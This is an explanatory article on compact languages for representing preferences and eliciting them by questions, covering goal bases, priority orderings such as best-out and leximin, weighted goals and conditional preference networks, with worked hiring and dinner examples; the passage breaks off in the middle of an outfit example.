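# Compact languages for preferences and how to elicit preferences by asking questions

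## What a preference model leaves open and what a preference language adds

A compact preference language is a formal notation for recording what a person prefers when there are too many options to list. Preference elicitation means finding out what to write in that notation, mostly by asking questions. Researchers in artificial intelligence have developed these languages since the 1990s, drawing on decision theory and on the logic of preference, a small branch of philosophy. Social choice theory, the study of voting and fair division, also needs them, because a group cannot combine its members' preferences until each member has a practical way to state them.

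The difficulty starts with the number of alternatives. In *Compact preference representation and combinatorial vote*, Lang (2004) imagines voters who must agree on a dinner menu of a first course, a main course, a dessert and a wine. With six choices for each, there are 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 possible menus. Lang's *Logical representation of preference & nonmonotonic reasoning* gives a larger example, a traveller choosing an airline ticket. With 50 destinations, 10 price ranges, 10 departure dates, 10 return dates and zero, one or two changes of plane, there are 150,000 possible tickets.

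Each complete menu or ticket is an alternative, and the courses, dates and prices are its features. A set of alternatives formed by all combinations of feature values is a combinatorial domain. Its size grows exponentially with the number of features, and each added yes-or-no feature doubles it. A table with one number per alternative needs 1,296 entries for the menus. Storing which alternative the person prefers in each pair takes space that grows with the square of the number of alternatives (Endriss, 2006, *Preference Representation in Combinatorial Domains*). There are 839,160 pairs of menus and more than 11 billion pairs of tickets.

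### The structure and the notation

The designer of any system that handles preferences first chooses a preference structure, a mathematical object that represents how a person values the alternatives, such as an ordering or a function that gives each alternative a number. This decision, called preference modelling, leaves open how to get from what the person says to that structure. The second decision, preference representation, supplies a language of short statements and a rule that turns any set of those statements into a structure. Brafman and Domshlak call this rule an interpretation function in *Preference Handling*.

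The rule for interpreting preference statements matters as much as the statements themselves. Brafman and Domshlak give the example "In a minivan I prefer automatic transmission to manual transmission". On the strongest reading, the speaker prefers every automatic minivan to every manual one, whatever their price or age. A weaker reading limits the claim to typical minivans, so someone has to define "typical". On the most cautious reading, called *ceteris paribus* (all else being equal), the speaker prefers an automatic minivan to a manual one if the two agree on every other feature. If minivans also differ in three other yes-or-no features, there are eight automatic and eight manual minivans. The strongest reading then ranks all 64 pairs of an automatic and a manual minivan, while the *ceteris paribus* reading ranks only eight.

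### Four kinds of preference structure

The simplest preference structure sorts alternatives into good and bad. Early work in artificial intelligence expressed this as a goal, a condition that a plan either meets or fails. Goals work poorly when people do not know what is available. Brafman and Domshlak observe that people then either ask for something unattainable and get nothing, or ask for too little and miss something better.

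An ordinal structure ranks alternatives but doesn't measure how far apart they are. A cardinal structure assigns each alternative a number, its utility, so it can represent how strong a preference is. Endriss also notes that an ordering cannot express that Ann likes one thing more than Bob likes another. Anyone can turn a complete ranking of finitely many alternatives into numbers, but the gaps between the numbers mean something only if the method that produced them gave the gaps a meaning. For example, scores of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same ranking as scores of 100, 2 and 1.

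In a fuzzy structure, each ordered pair of alternatives receives a degree between 0 and 1. If only 0 and 1 are allowed, the structure is an ordinary ordering. *Preference Modelling* (Öztürk, Tsoukiàs and Vincke, 2003) gives the example of two cars that score 8 and 7 out of 10. The buyer leans towards the first but isn't sure, and the statement that the first is better gets a degree of 0.75. The paper also lists several things a degree might record, including the intensity of the preference, its credibility, and the proportion of people who share it. A designer has to choose one of these before the degree is useful.

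### Indifference and incomparability

Most of the languages for orderings build on the relation "at least as good as", written ≽. It is a preorder if every alternative is at least as good as itself (reflexivity) and if A ≽ C whenever A ≽ B and B ≽ C (transitivity). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the other relations in terms of this one. A is strictly better than B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. The person is indifferent between A and B, written A ∼ B, when both hold. A and B are incomparable when neither holds.

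Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse because the person names no favourite in either case, but they behave differently when a third alternative is introduced. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between a ticket to Rome and a ticket to Delhi, and the airline then takes 20 euros off the Rome fare. The cheaper Rome ticket is strictly better than the old one, which is as good as Delhi, so by transitivity the cheaper ticket is at least as good as Delhi. If Delhi were also at least as good as the cheaper ticket, the old Rome ticket would be at least as good as its discounted version, which is a contradiction. The traveller must therefore strictly prefer the cheaper Rome ticket to Delhi. Öztürk and colleagues include this property in their definition of a preorder that allows incomparability, so anything strictly better than one of two equally good alternatives is also strictly better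 than the other.

No such rule holds for incomparable alternatives. If the traveller has no view on how Rome compares with Delhi, she may well still have none after the discount. A program that records this as indifference will then derive preferences she never expressed.

Incomparability also has more than one source. For Lang, it means that no preference between the two alternatives has been expressed. Öztürk and colleagues list lack of information, ambiguity and conflict between several points of view as causes, and they describe logics with four truth values that can represent ignorance and conflict separately. The distinction matters in practice because more information may remove ignorance, but a person torn between two considerations can know all the facts and still be unable to rank the options.

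Transitivity is an idealisation. Nobody can taste one extra milligram of sugar in a cup of tea. If indifference were transitive, a long enough chain of cups, each with one milligram more than the last, would make a drinker indifferent between unsweetened tea and syrup. Öztürk and colleagues discuss structures that drop the assumption. The compact languages mostly keep it, because it lets a program derive many comparisons from a few.

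### Formulas as descriptions of alternatives

Kaci, Lang and Perny (2020), in *Compact Representations of Preferences*, divide the languages into graphical languages, which combine local preferences with a graph of the dependencies between features, and languages based on propositional logic. Propositional logic uses variables that are either true or false and combines them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). If each variable stands for a yes-or-no feature, assigning true or false to every variable fully describes one alternative. The assignments that make a formula true are called its models, and a short formula can pick out a very large set of alternatives.

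Not every assignment need be possible. Lang describes an employer who must recruit at least one and at most two of three candidates, a, b and c. The constraint is

(a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c)

where the first bracket excludes hiring nobody and the second excludes hiring all three. Of the eight assignments, six are models of the constraint, and these are the real alternatives. If the employer's only wish is to hire a, the formula "a" divides the six into three good ones (a alone, a with b, a with c) and three bad ones. A goal base, a set of such formulas usually with weights or priorities, gives finer distinctions.

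Features with more than two values fit the same scheme. Three yes-or-no variables have eight combinations, enough to code six desserts, leaving two unused. The dinner menu therefore takes 12 variables, which have 4,096 assignments, and a constraint rules out the 2,800 that don't correspond to a menu.

Lang starts from logic because it is compact and structured, it is fairly close to the way people express their wishes, and computer scientists have studied its algorithms for a long time. But while people do say "white wine if we have fish", few would write a nested formula with brackets, and Lang thinks it is often unreasonable to expect voters to specify complex logical objects without help.

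### Preferential independence

Short descriptions are possible only because preferences have some regularity. The basic regularity is preferential independence. If the features are divided into two groups, Y and Z, then Y is preferentially independent of Z when the ranking of the values of Y does not depend on the values of Z. In symbols, for any two values y₁ and y₂ of Y and any value z of Z, if y₁z ≽ y₂z then y₁z′ ≽ y₂z′ for every other value z′.

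A diner who wants white wine with fish and red wine with meat reverses her ranking of wines when the main course changes, so her preference for wine is not independent of the main course. Her preference for the main course may still be independent of the wine, if she would rather eat fish than meat with either wine. Preferential independence can therefore hold in only one direction, unlike independence in probability theory. Brafman and Domshlak give the example of a car buyer who prefers a lower price whatever the brand, but whose preference for brand depends on price, since she prefers Toyota among cheap cars and BMW among expensive ones.

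A weaker condition is often more realistic. Once the main course is fixed, the diner's choice of wine may no longer depend on the dessert. Wine is then conditionally independent of dessert given the main course. A CP-net, or conditional preference network, records this pattern as a graph.

If all four courses were independent, the menu problem would split into four problems with six options each. Under the stronger assumption that a menu's utility is the sum of one number per course, 24 numbers would replace 1,296. But such sums are restrictive. In Brafman and Domshlak's example, a sum would imply that anyone who likes milk in coffee also likes it in tea.

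Treating preferences as independent when they are not can lead a group to a very bad decision. *Preference Handling in Combinatorial Domains* (Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with a local referendum in which five voters decide, in separate votes, whether to build a swimming pool and whether to build a tennis court. Two voters most want the pool alone, two most want the court alone, and all four consider building both the worst outcome. The fifth wants both. Such voters tend to answer each question as if the other will go their way, so the first two vote for the pool and against the court, and the next two do the reverse. With the fifth voter's support, each project wins by three votes to two, so the town builds both, the worst outcome for four of the five voters.

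The choice of features can mislead in a similar way, because a preference that depends on something the designer left out can look like a change of mind. Lang gives the example of a speaker who would rather give a talk on Tuesday than on Monday, but asks for Monday after learning that the pope will visit the laboratory that day. His preference has reversed if the day is the only feature in the language. Adding the pope's attendance as a feature shows that his ranking of the combinations of day and attendance has not changed, and that only the available combinations have.

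### Four tests for a language

Lang lists four issues on which to judge a preference language: expressive power, succinctness, the cost of computation and elicitation.

A language's expressive power is the range of preference structures it can represent. A plain table of utilities can represent any of them. A sum of one number per feature cannot, for example, rank white wine above red with fish and red above white with meat. More expressive power is not always better. Chevaleyre and colleagues say that a language should ideally cover the structures of interest and no others.

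One language is at least as succinct as another if we can translate every expression of the second into an equivalent expression of the first with at most polynomial growth in length. Which language is shorter can depend on the preferences being expressed, as an example from Endriss shows. He compares two ways of writing the value of a bundle of goods. The first is a table that lists each bundle with a nonzero value, along with that value. The second assigns a coefficient to each good and to each set of goods, where a set's coefficient is the extra benefit of owning its members together. The value of a bundle is then the sum of the coefficients of all the goods and sets of goods it contains.

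Neither the table nor the second form is at least as succinct as the other. If there are 20 goods and a bundle is worth the number of goods it contains, the second form needs 20 coefficients, one per good, while the table needs 1,048,575 entries. If instead each single good is worth 1 and every other bundle is worth nothing, the table needs only 20 entries. In the second form, each pair then needs a coefficient of −2 to cancel the 1 + 1 from its members, each triple needs +3 to correct for its pairs, and the pattern continues until all 1,048,575 non-empty sets have a coefficient.

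No notation can describe every ranking briefly. The 1,296 menus have 1,296! possible strict rankings (1,296 × 1,295 × 1,294 × ... × 1), and most of these take roughly 11,500 binary digits or more to write down in any notation. Using a compact language in effect means assuming that real preferences are among the few rankings it can describe briefly.

A preference language affects how much computation a program needs to compare two alternatives, check whether anything beats a given one, or find the best. When utility is a sum of one number per feature, the program can find the best alternative by maximising each number separately. With an unstructured table, it has to search every row. Some tasks can also be harder than others within a single language. Brafman and Domshlak describe utilities that are sums of overlapping parts, each covering a few features. Comparing two alternatives is easy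 with these utilities, but finding the best one can be much harder.

Ease of elicitation concerns the person answering the questions. Brafman and Domshlak remark that people readily say they like vanilla, but do not say that vanilla is worth $5.20 to them. How much this matters depends on the setting, since a shopper on a website will give a few seconds and no technical knowledge, while someone with a large decision to make may sit down with a professional analyst. Chevaleyre and colleagues add a fifth criterion, cognitive relevance, which is how closely the language resembles the way people think about their preferences. They admit that it is harder to assess than the others. It mostly affects elicitation, so the two can be treated together.

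### The questions a system can ask

Computer scientists call a question to the person a query. The main kinds differ in how much work it takes to answer them and how much the answers reveal about the person's preferences.

- A comparison query shows two alternatives and asks which is better. A system can also show several at once, and a person who picks the best of five has in effect answered four comparisons.
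- A membership query, a term from the theory of machine learning, asks how one given case falls under the thing to be learned. When that thing is a preference ordering, the case is usually a pair of alternatives, and the query amounts to a comparison.
- An equivalence query presents the learner's whole current model and asks for a counterexample if the model is wrong. One counterexample can be very informative, but to find it the person has to examine the model.
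- A value query asks for a number: how much is this menu, or this bundle of goods, worth to you?
- A demand query states a price for every good and asks which bundle the person would buy at those prices.

How much a system can learn from an answer depends on what it assumes about the structure of the user's preferences. Suppose a holidaymaker prefers a spa in Barcelona to a spa in Madrid. If the system assumes nothing about structure, it learns only how she compares those two holidays. If it assumes that location is preferentially independent of the type of accommodation, it can also conclude, as Brafman and Domshlak explain, that she prefers a rented apartment in Barcelona to a similar one in Madrid. The system can draw this conclusion without asking another question, but it may be wrong if the assumption is false.

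### Learning enough to choose

A system may try to learn the whole preference structure or only as much of it as the decision requires. Ranking all 1,296 menus from best to worst, with no assumption about structure, takes at least about 11,500 yes-or-no answers in the worst case. Finding only the best menu takes 1,295 comparisons, because every other menu has to lose at least once. If the four courses are independent, five comparisons are enough to find the best option for each course, so 20 are enough to find the best menu.

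Those 20 answers leave nearly everything else open. They do not show whether the diner would accept a worse starter in exchange for a better dessert, but that doesn't matter for choosing the best menu. As Brafman and Domshlak put it, a partial model is sufficient when it contains the right part. Good elicitation is largely a matter of asking for that part first. People may stop answering at any time, so a system needs a reasonable recommendation ready after each reply. It can stop asking once the regret, which is the utility lost by choosing one alternative when another was better, cannot be large.

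Asking only enough questions to find the best menu is a disadvantage when circumstances change. Suppose the diner's favourite menu turns out to exceed her budget. She now has to give something up, but the system never asked which course she would rather downgrade. A system that had learned her full preference structure could answer at once, whereas one that had learned just enough for the first choice has to ask her more questions.

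## A hiring decision written as weighted and ranked goals

An employer can hire at most three of five candidates, A, B, C, D and E. There are 26 possible teams: ten of three people, ten of two, five of one, and the empty team. Lang's *Logical representation of preference & nonmonotonic reasoning* describes the employer's preferences over all 26 teams with nine goals, each a formula with a weight.

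| Goal | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| B ∨ C | +5 | Only B and C can teach logic |
| A ∨ C | +6 | Only A and C can teach databases |
| A ∧ B | −3 | A and B would be in the same group |
| D ∧ E | −3 | D and E would be in the same group |
| D | +10 | D is the best candidate |
| E | +8 | E is the second best |
| A | +6 | A is the third best |
| B | +4 | B is the fourth best |
| C | +2 | C is the fifth best |

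These nine pairs are a goal base. The utility of a team M is the sum of the weights of the formulas that are true of it:

u(M) = Σ { wᵢ : M ⊨ φᵢ }

where φᵢ is a goal, wᵢ is its weight, and M ⊨ φᵢ means that φᵢ is true of M.

### Adding up the weights

The team {A, C, D} earns 5 for logic, 6 for databases, and 10, 6 and 2 for the three people, for a total of 29. The team {C, D, E} earns 5 + 6 + 10 + 8 + 2 = 31 but loses 3 because D and E would be in the same group, so its score is 28. Lang's slides omit that deduction and put {C, D, E} first with 31. With the deduction, {A, C, D} ranks first, followed by {C, D, E} and {A, B, D} with 28, then {A, C, E}, {A, D, E} and {B, C, D} with 27.

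C is the weakest candidate but belongs to the winning team, because only C can teach both subjects. A team of the three strongest candidates, A, D and E, would have nobody to teach logic.

The slip in the slides also shows how one more statement can change the result. If the employer had never mentioned the clash between D and E, {C, D, E} would have been the best team. Lang points out that in almost all the languages he surveys, a new statement can overturn a comparison that followed from earlier ones. The exception is the language of *ceteris paribus* statements, where new statements only add comparisons. With goal bases, a system's conclusions are therefore provisional while it is still asking questions.

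*Expressive Power and Succinctness of Propositional Languages for Preference Representation* (Coste-Marquis, Lang and colleagues, 2004) uses an equivalent form in which each weight is a penalty for missing a goal. The −3 for hiring both D and E becomes a penalty of 3 for violating ¬(D ∧ E). {A, C, D} misses only E and B, so it has a penalty of 8 + 4 = 12, while {C, D, E} has a penalty of 13. Each team's penalty is 41 minus its score, so both forms rank the teams in the same order.

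The best team depends on how the penalties are combined as well as on their size. Possibilistic logic scores a team by its largest penalty instead of the sum. Under that rule the best team is {A, D, E}, whose largest penalty is 5, for lacking a logic teacher. Every other team incurs a penalty of at least 6. If the employer gives no weights and just counts the goals each team meets, four teams tie for best with seven each: {A, C, D}, {A, C, E}, {B, C, D} and {B, C, E}.

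A goal base also differs from an ordinary set of logical statements in that a goal that follows from the others isn't redundant, because it can still affect the ranking. In Lang (2003), *Logical preference representation and combinatorial vote*, one voter has the goals a and a ∨ b, the second of which follows from the first. Alternatives with a meet both goals, those with only b meet one, and those with neither meet none, so the pair expresses "a, or failing that b".

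### Ranking goals without numbers

Sums allow compensation: enough small goals can make up for missing a large one. An employer who doesn't want this can sort the goals into priority levels, which takes no numbers. Lang sorts them as follows, with level 1 the most important:

- Level 1: B ∨ C, A ∨ C, ¬(A ∧ B), ¬(D ∧ E)
- Level 2: A, D
- Level 3: E
- Level 4: B, C

Priority levels alone do not determine how to compare two teams that each miss some goal. Researchers had already met this difficulty when deciding what to conclude from ranked pieces of information that contradict each other. Benferhat, Cayrol and colleagues studied several solutions in *Inconsistency management and prioritized syntax-based entailment*, and three of these have become standard orderings for preferences.

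**Best-out.** The grade of a team M is the smallest r(i) among the goals it misses, where r(i) is the level of goal i and level 1 is the most important. A higher grade is better. Nine teams meet every goal at level 1. Of these, only {A, C, D} also meets both goals at level 2, and it gets grade 3 because it lacks E. The other eight get grade 2, and the remaining 17 get grade 1. This ordering is coarse. Hiring C alone is as good as hiring B, C and D, and hiring nobody is as good as hiring C, D and E.

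The **discrimin** ordering leaves out goals that both teams meet or both miss, then compares the teams at the most important level where they differ. If every difference at that level favours the same team, that team is better, and if the differences go both ways, the teams are incomparable. {C, D} is better than C alone because D is an extra goal at level 2. But {C, D} and {A, C} are incomparable, since one has D and the other has A.

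**Leximin** compares teams only by how many goals they meet at each level. The team that meets more goals at level 1 is better. If the teams tie, the count at level 2 decides, and so on. {C, D} and {A, C} have the same count at every level, so they are equally good.

Lang notes that any strict preference under best-out also holds under discrimin, and any strict preference under discrimin also holds under leximin. The three orderings therefore never rank two teams in opposite orders, and leximin draws the most distinctions. The table lists eight of the teams from best to worst under leximin.

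| Team | Weighted score | Best-out grade | Goals met at levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, C, D} | 29 | 3 | 4, 2, 0, 1 |
| {A, C, E} | 27 | 2 | 4, 1, 1, 1 |
| {B, C, D} | 27 | 2 | 4, 1, 0, 2 |
| {C, D} | 23 | 2 | 4, 1, 0, 1 |
| {A, C} | 19 | 2 | 4, 1, 0, 1 |
| {C} | 13 | 2 | 4, 0, 0, 1 |
| {A, B, D} | 28 | 1 | 3, 2, 0, 1 |
| {C, D, E} | 28 | 1 | 3, 1, 1, 1 |

Suppose the employer has already chosen C and D and is considering E for the third post. Under the weights, E adds 8 and the clash with D subtracts 3, so the score rises from 23 to 28. Under all three priority orderings, the employer should leave the post empty, because avoiding the clash is a level 1 goal and hiring E is only a level 3 goal. Under leximin, even C alone is better than {C, D, E}, although C alone has a weighted score of 13 and {C, D, E} has 28.

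With all five candidates available, weights and priorities lead to the same choice, {A, C, D}. If A takes another job, the best team by weight is {C, D, E}, with 28 points to 27 for {B, C, D}, but discrimin and leximin both rank {B, C, D} first. Best-out leaves six teams tied.

Leximin can also be written with weights if they drop steeply enough from one level to the next. Weights of 18, 6, 3 and 1 for goals at levels 1 to 4 reproduce the leximin order here, because one goal at any level outweighs all the goals below it combined. {C, D} then scores 79 and {C, D, E} scores 64.

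### Near misses, second choices and conditional wishes

So far, a goal is either met or missed. If the employer wants both C and D, a team with C but not D fails this goal, just as a team with neither does. Distance to goals counts how many yes-or-no features would have to change to meet the goal, so a team gets credit for coming close. {C} is one change away and the empty team is two away. The program multiplies each distance by the goal's weight and adds the results, and the team with the smallest total is best.

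The distance to a goal depends on whether the changed team must be a permitted one. {A, B, E} is two changes from having both C and D, but making only those changes would mean hiring all five people. If the result has to be a permitted team, as Lang's slides require, two of the original three must also leave, and the distance is four. Distances also depend on how the designer codes the features. When three yes-or-no variables encode six desserts, as in the menu example, two desserts may be one change apart or three because of coding choices that don't matter to the diner.

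Ordered disjunction lets a person name second choices directly. Brewka, Benferhat and Le Berre introduced it in 2002 as part of qualitative choice logic. The formula (B ∧ C) × (B ∨ C) means "ideally both B and C, otherwise at least one of them". An alternative gets degree 1 if it achieves the first option, degree 2 if it achieves only the second, and degree 3 if it achieves neither. To compare two alternatives, a program counts how many of the person's formulas each one satisfies to degree 1. If they tie, it counts the formulas satisfied to degree 2, and so on.

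Lang applies this to a version of the hiring problem with at most two posts and six such formulas. {A, E} achieves the first option on three formulas and {A, B} on two, so {A, E} is better, even though it includes nobody who can teach logic. The comparison works like leximin. Coste-Marquis and colleagues report that each language translates into the other with only polynomial growth in length, whereas Lang's 2003 survey had described the translation into ranked goals as not polynomial.

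Conditional desires handle wishes that have exceptions. "Ideally G if C" means that among the alternatives where C holds, all the best ones satisfy G. Lang gives the example of a diner who ideally wants coffee at the end of dinner, but ideally wants no coffee if there are no cigarettes. These wishes are consistent because the best dinner ends with both coffee and cigarettes, while the best dinner without cigarettes ends without coffee.

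Many different orderings usually satisfy a set of conditional desires, so a program needs a way to pick one. The cautious method accepts only the comparisons that hold in every such ordering, which leaves very few. In Lang's example with two features, a and b, the single desire "ideally a" implies no preference between any two alternatives, because it restricts only the best alternative and the others could be in any order.

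A bolder method, called Z-ranking, selects the ordering that places each alternative as high as the desires allow. It works in three steps:

1. Find the desires that some alternative can fulfil in their own context without violating any other desire. These are the general ones. The wish for coffee qualifies, because a dinner with coffee and cigarettes violates nothing.
2. Set these aside and repeat the test on the rest, giving higher priority to the desires that pass later. The exception for dinners without cigarettes passes only in the second round, because fulfilling it means going without coffee.
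3. Treat each desire as an ordinary goal, "if C then G", and apply the best-out ordering to these ranked goals.

Best-out has a defect called the drowning effect. Suppose the diner also ideally wants dessert, and there are no cigarettes. The best she can do is skip coffee, which violates her general wish for coffee. Her wish for dessert has the same priority, so skipping dessert too does not lower the grade further. Best-out therefore ranks the dinners with and without dessert equally, although what she said about coffee has no bearing on dessert. Under the cautious method the two dinners are incomparable, which is no more helpful. Lang and others fixed this by requiring each violated desire to cause an explicit loss of utility.

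Some everyday wishes conflict on this reading because they leave out an assumption about what is normal. In another of Lang's examples, a traveller would like a ticket to Rome and would like a ticket to Amsterdam, but would not like both. If the best situations all include a Rome ticket and all include an Amsterdam ticket, they include both, which contradicts the last wish. Lang resolves this by adding a second ordering, which ranks situations by how normal they are. Having neither ticket is the most normal situation, so "I would like a ticket to Rome" compares having only the Rome ticket with having none. The traveller can then consistently rank either ticket alone above no ticket, and no ticket above both.

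### What goal bases can express, and at what length

Coste-Marquis and colleagues compared these languages by the preorders they can express. A preorder is complete if any two options can be compared. Lang's 2003 survey covers how much computation the languages require. In the table, a comparison is easy if the time it takes grows at most polynomially with the size of the goal base, and hard if no known method is fast in every case.

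| Language | Preorders it can express | Comparing two alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties | All complete ones | Easy |
| Distance to goals | All complete ones | Hard in general |
| Best-out | All complete ones | Easy |
| Leximin | All complete ones | Easy |
| Discrimin | All, including incomplete ones | Easy |
| Conditional desires, cautious method | Not even all complete ones | Hard |
| Conditional desires, Z-ranking | All complete ones | Hard |

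An employer who cannot compare A with D can therefore say so in the discrimin language. In the languages limited to complete preorders, a program has to record either a preference between the two or a tie.

The languages also differ greatly in succinctness. With no limit on hiring, five candidates form 32 possible combinations. Five goals with penalties of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 give a strict ranking of them, because each combination has a different total. Leximin also needs only five goals, one per level. Best-out produces only one grade per level, plus one for meeting every goal, so it needs 31 levels. Each further candidate adds one goal to the penalty version and doubles the number of best-out grades needed.

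No language in the comparison is the most succinct for all preferences. For each one, some expressions in another language cannot be translated into it without growing more than polynomially. Best-out and Z-ranking are the least succinct, since their expressions can be translated with only polynomial growth into every other language except the one with cautious conditional desires. Some of these results depend on widely believed but unproved conjectures about computation, others apply only when formulas have a restricted form, and most assume that the translation adds no new variables. It was still unknown whether leximin can be as succinct as penalties.

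These results concern orderings. In *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals*, Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues (2009) studied which utility functions a goal base can produce when the weights are added up. The answer depends on which formulas and weights the language allows. Even a language that allows only conjunctions of positive atoms, such as A ∧ B, with no "or" and no "not", and ⊤, a formula that is true of every alternative, can produce every utility function over sets. Apart from ⊤, this is the earlier form with a coefficient for each good and each set of goods.

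Endriss (2009), in *Computational Social Choice*, gives a short proof that works upwards from the empty set. The hiring scores for teams drawn from A, B and C illustrate it:

| Team | Score | Weight of its conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| {A} | 12 | 12 |
| {B} | 9 | 9 |
| {C} | 13 | 13 |
| {A, B} | 18 | 18 − 12 − 9 = −3 |
| {A, C} | 19 | 19 − 12 − 13 = −6 |
| {B, C} | 17 | 17 − 9 − 13 = −5 |
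| {A, B, C} | 20 | 20 − (12 + 9 + 13 − 3 − 6 − 5) = 0 |

The weight of each conjunction is the team's score minus the weights of all the smaller teams inside it. Whatever numbers stand in the score column, the procedure gives weights that reproduce them. At each step only one weight is still unknown, so the solution is also unique. As a formula, the weight for a set X is

w(X) = Σ over all Y ⊆ X of (−1)^|X∖Y| · u(Y)

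where |X∖Y| is the number of members of X that are not in Y.

The full hiring problem also takes nine goals in this form: 12 for A, 9 for B, 13 for C, 10 for D, 8 for E, −3 for A ∧ B, −6 for A ∧ C, −5 for B ∧ C and −3 for D ∧ E. But this form sometimes needs a weight for every non-empty set, as with the 20 goods in the earlier example. That happens when a team is worth 1 whenever it has at least one member, even though a single goal joining all the candidates with "or" expresses the same preference.

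Uckelman and colleagues show that "and" and "or" are symmetrical here. If a team is worth 1 only when everyone is in it, one conjunction is enough, while disjunctions of positive atoms take exponential space. Allowing "not" removes this difference, making weighted conjunctions and weighted disjunctions equally succinct. Unrestricted formulas are more succinct still. The paper's example is a function worth 1 for sets with an even number of members and −1 for sets with an odd number. For n features, a formula with at most n² literals can express it, but the number of conjunctions needed grows exponentially with the square root of n.

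The best alternative is easy to find in two cases. One is when an alternative's value is a sum of one number per feature. The other is when the formulas contain no "not" and all weights are positive, because the best alternative then has every feature. This second case is of little use to an employer who can hire only three people. In the other languages that Uckelman and colleagues study, which allow goals about pairs of features, finding the best alternative is NP-complete, so every known method needs a search that grows exponentially with the number of features in the worst case.

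### Where the weights would come from

Uckelman and colleagues don't address elicitation and take the weights as given. The employer would have to supply them, but an obvious question such as "How much is A worth to you?" has no single answer, because A's value depends on who else is hired. Hiring A alone adds 12 points, adding A to a team of C and D adds 6, and adding A to a team of B and C adds only 3. The 6 in Lang's goal base is the value of A when somebody else can teach databases and B is not on the team. An employer who answers 12 and also lists having a database teacher as a goal counts the teaching twice.

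Different weights can also represent the same preferences. If D is worth 10, E is worth 8 and having both subtracts 3, the employer could instead say that D is worth 7, E is worth 5 and having at least one of them adds 3. Both versions give 10 for D alone, 8 for E alone and 15 for the pair, so it would be pointless to ask the employer whether the "true" weight of D is 10 or 7.

Small errors can change the decision. {A, C, D} leads {C, D, E} by one point, so if the penalty for the clash between D and E is 1 instead of 3, {C, D, E} wins by one point. Few employers could justify choosing 3 over 1. Lang regards the difficulty of getting such numbers from people as the main problem with weighted goals. Comparing whole teams is easier. If the employer prefers {A, C, D} to {C, D, E}, the weight of A plus the penalty for the clash must exceed the weight of E. Later methods use such inequalities to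 narrow the possible weights.

Priorities don't need numbers, but Lang thinks that the lack of compensation limits their use. The hiring example shows what they lose. By the weights, {C, E} is better than {A, C}, and these teams differ only on goals E and A, so any priority ordering that agrees must place E above A. {C, D, E} is also better than {C, D}, so E must be above avoiding the clash as well. Leximin would then have to rank {C, D, E} above {A, C, D}, but by the weights {A, C, D} is better. No way of sorting these nine goals into levels reproduces the weighted order, because E's weight of 8 is more than 6 or 3 alone but less than their sum. Leximin can express every complete preorder, so it can express this one with other formulas, but those formulas would no longer be the employer's own reasons.

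Priorities suit an employer who would leave a post empty to keep D and E out of the same group. An employer who only finds the clash inconvenient needs a way to express how inconvenient it is, because placing the goal at level 1 greatly overstates it.

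## Conditional preference networks for choosing a dinner or an outfit

The employer in the hiring example had to give each goal a weight or a priority level. Most everyday statements of preference leave this out. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who once told his wife that a round table would be better for their living room than a square one. He meant this *ceteris paribus*, comparing tables of about the same height, wood, finish and price, and he thinks most of the preferences people express or act on are of this type.

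Sören Halldén began the philosophical analysis of such statements in 1957, and Georg Henrik von Wright published a logic of preference in 1963. In artificial intelligence, Jon Doyle, Michael Wellman and others introduced a "logic of relative desire" in 1991, which resembles von Wright's logic but supports more complicated inferences. Unlike this earlier work, the CP-net uses preferential independence to store the statements compactly. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues introduced it in *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (1999) and gave a fuller account in 2004.

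A CP-net has two parts. One is a directed graph with an arrow to each feature from its parents, the features on which the preference over it depends. The other is a set of tables, one per feature. For each combination u of values of X's parents, the table for X ranks the values of X. If it ranks x above x′ given u, then

x u y ≻ x′ u y

for every combination y of values of the remaining features. To build a net, a person names the parents of each feature and then fills in the tables, or a program infers both from her answers to questions.

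### Four dinners in order

In the smallest example from Boutilier and colleagues, a diner chooses a soup and a wine. Soup is the parent of wine.

| Feature | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | None | Fish ≻ vegetable |
| Wine | Fish soup | White ≻ red |
| Wine | Vegetable soup | Red ≻ white |

Each row ranks swaps, which are pairs of alternatives that differ in exactly one feature. Starting from fish soup with white wine, we can make the dinner worse one feature at a time:

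1. Change the wine to red. This is worse because the diner prefers white wine with fish soup.
2. Change the soup to vegetable. This is worse because she prefers fish soup whatever the wine.
3. Change the wine back to white. This is worse because she prefers red wine with vegetable soup.

These changes pass through all four dinners, so transitivity gives the full order:

fish, white ≻ fish, red ≻ vegetable, red ≻ vegetable, white

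In step 2, fish soup with red wine ranks above vegetable soup with red wine, which the diner may not have intended. The first dinner violates her preference about wine, while the second has the right wine but violates her preference about soup, so violating the parent's preference counts as worse than violating the child's. This follows from the *ceteris paribus* reading of the first row, under which she prefers fish soup whatever the wine, even one that doesn't suit it. If she cares more about matching the wine to the soup than about which soup she gets, the first row is false, because with red wine she would rather have vegetable soup. Her preference about soup then depends on the wine too.

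Violating a parent's preference is worse than violating a child's, but this only applies when comparing one violation of each, and the tables may not settle other cases. Suppose the diner also chooses a main course and prefers meat to fish. She doesn't want two fish courses, so she prefers fish soup if the main course is meat and vegetable soup if it is fish. Wine still depends only on the soup. The eight possible dinners form 28 pairs, and the five rows of the tables determine the better dinner in 27 of them. They don't determine whether she prefers meat with vegetable soup and white wine or fish with vegetable soup and red wine. The meat dinner has the wrong soup for the main course and the wrong wine for the soup, while the fish dinner only has the wrong main course. Some rankings that agree with every table put the meat dinner higher, and others put the fish dinner higher.

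One alternative dominates another in a conditional preference network if it is better in every ranking that agrees with all the network's tables. If neither dominates the other, the two are incomparable. Boutilier and colleagues prove that in an acyclic network, where no path of arrows leads back to its starting point, one alternative dominates another exactly when a chain of improving changes, each to a single feature, leads from the worse alternative to the better one.

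### Choosing an outfit

The evening-dress example has a jacket, trousers and a shirt. The wearer prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. If the jacket and trousers are the same colour, a white shirt would look too colourless, so he prefers a red one. If their colours differ, a red shirt would be too flashy, so he prefers a white one. In the network, the jacket and trousers have no parents, and both are parents of the shirt.

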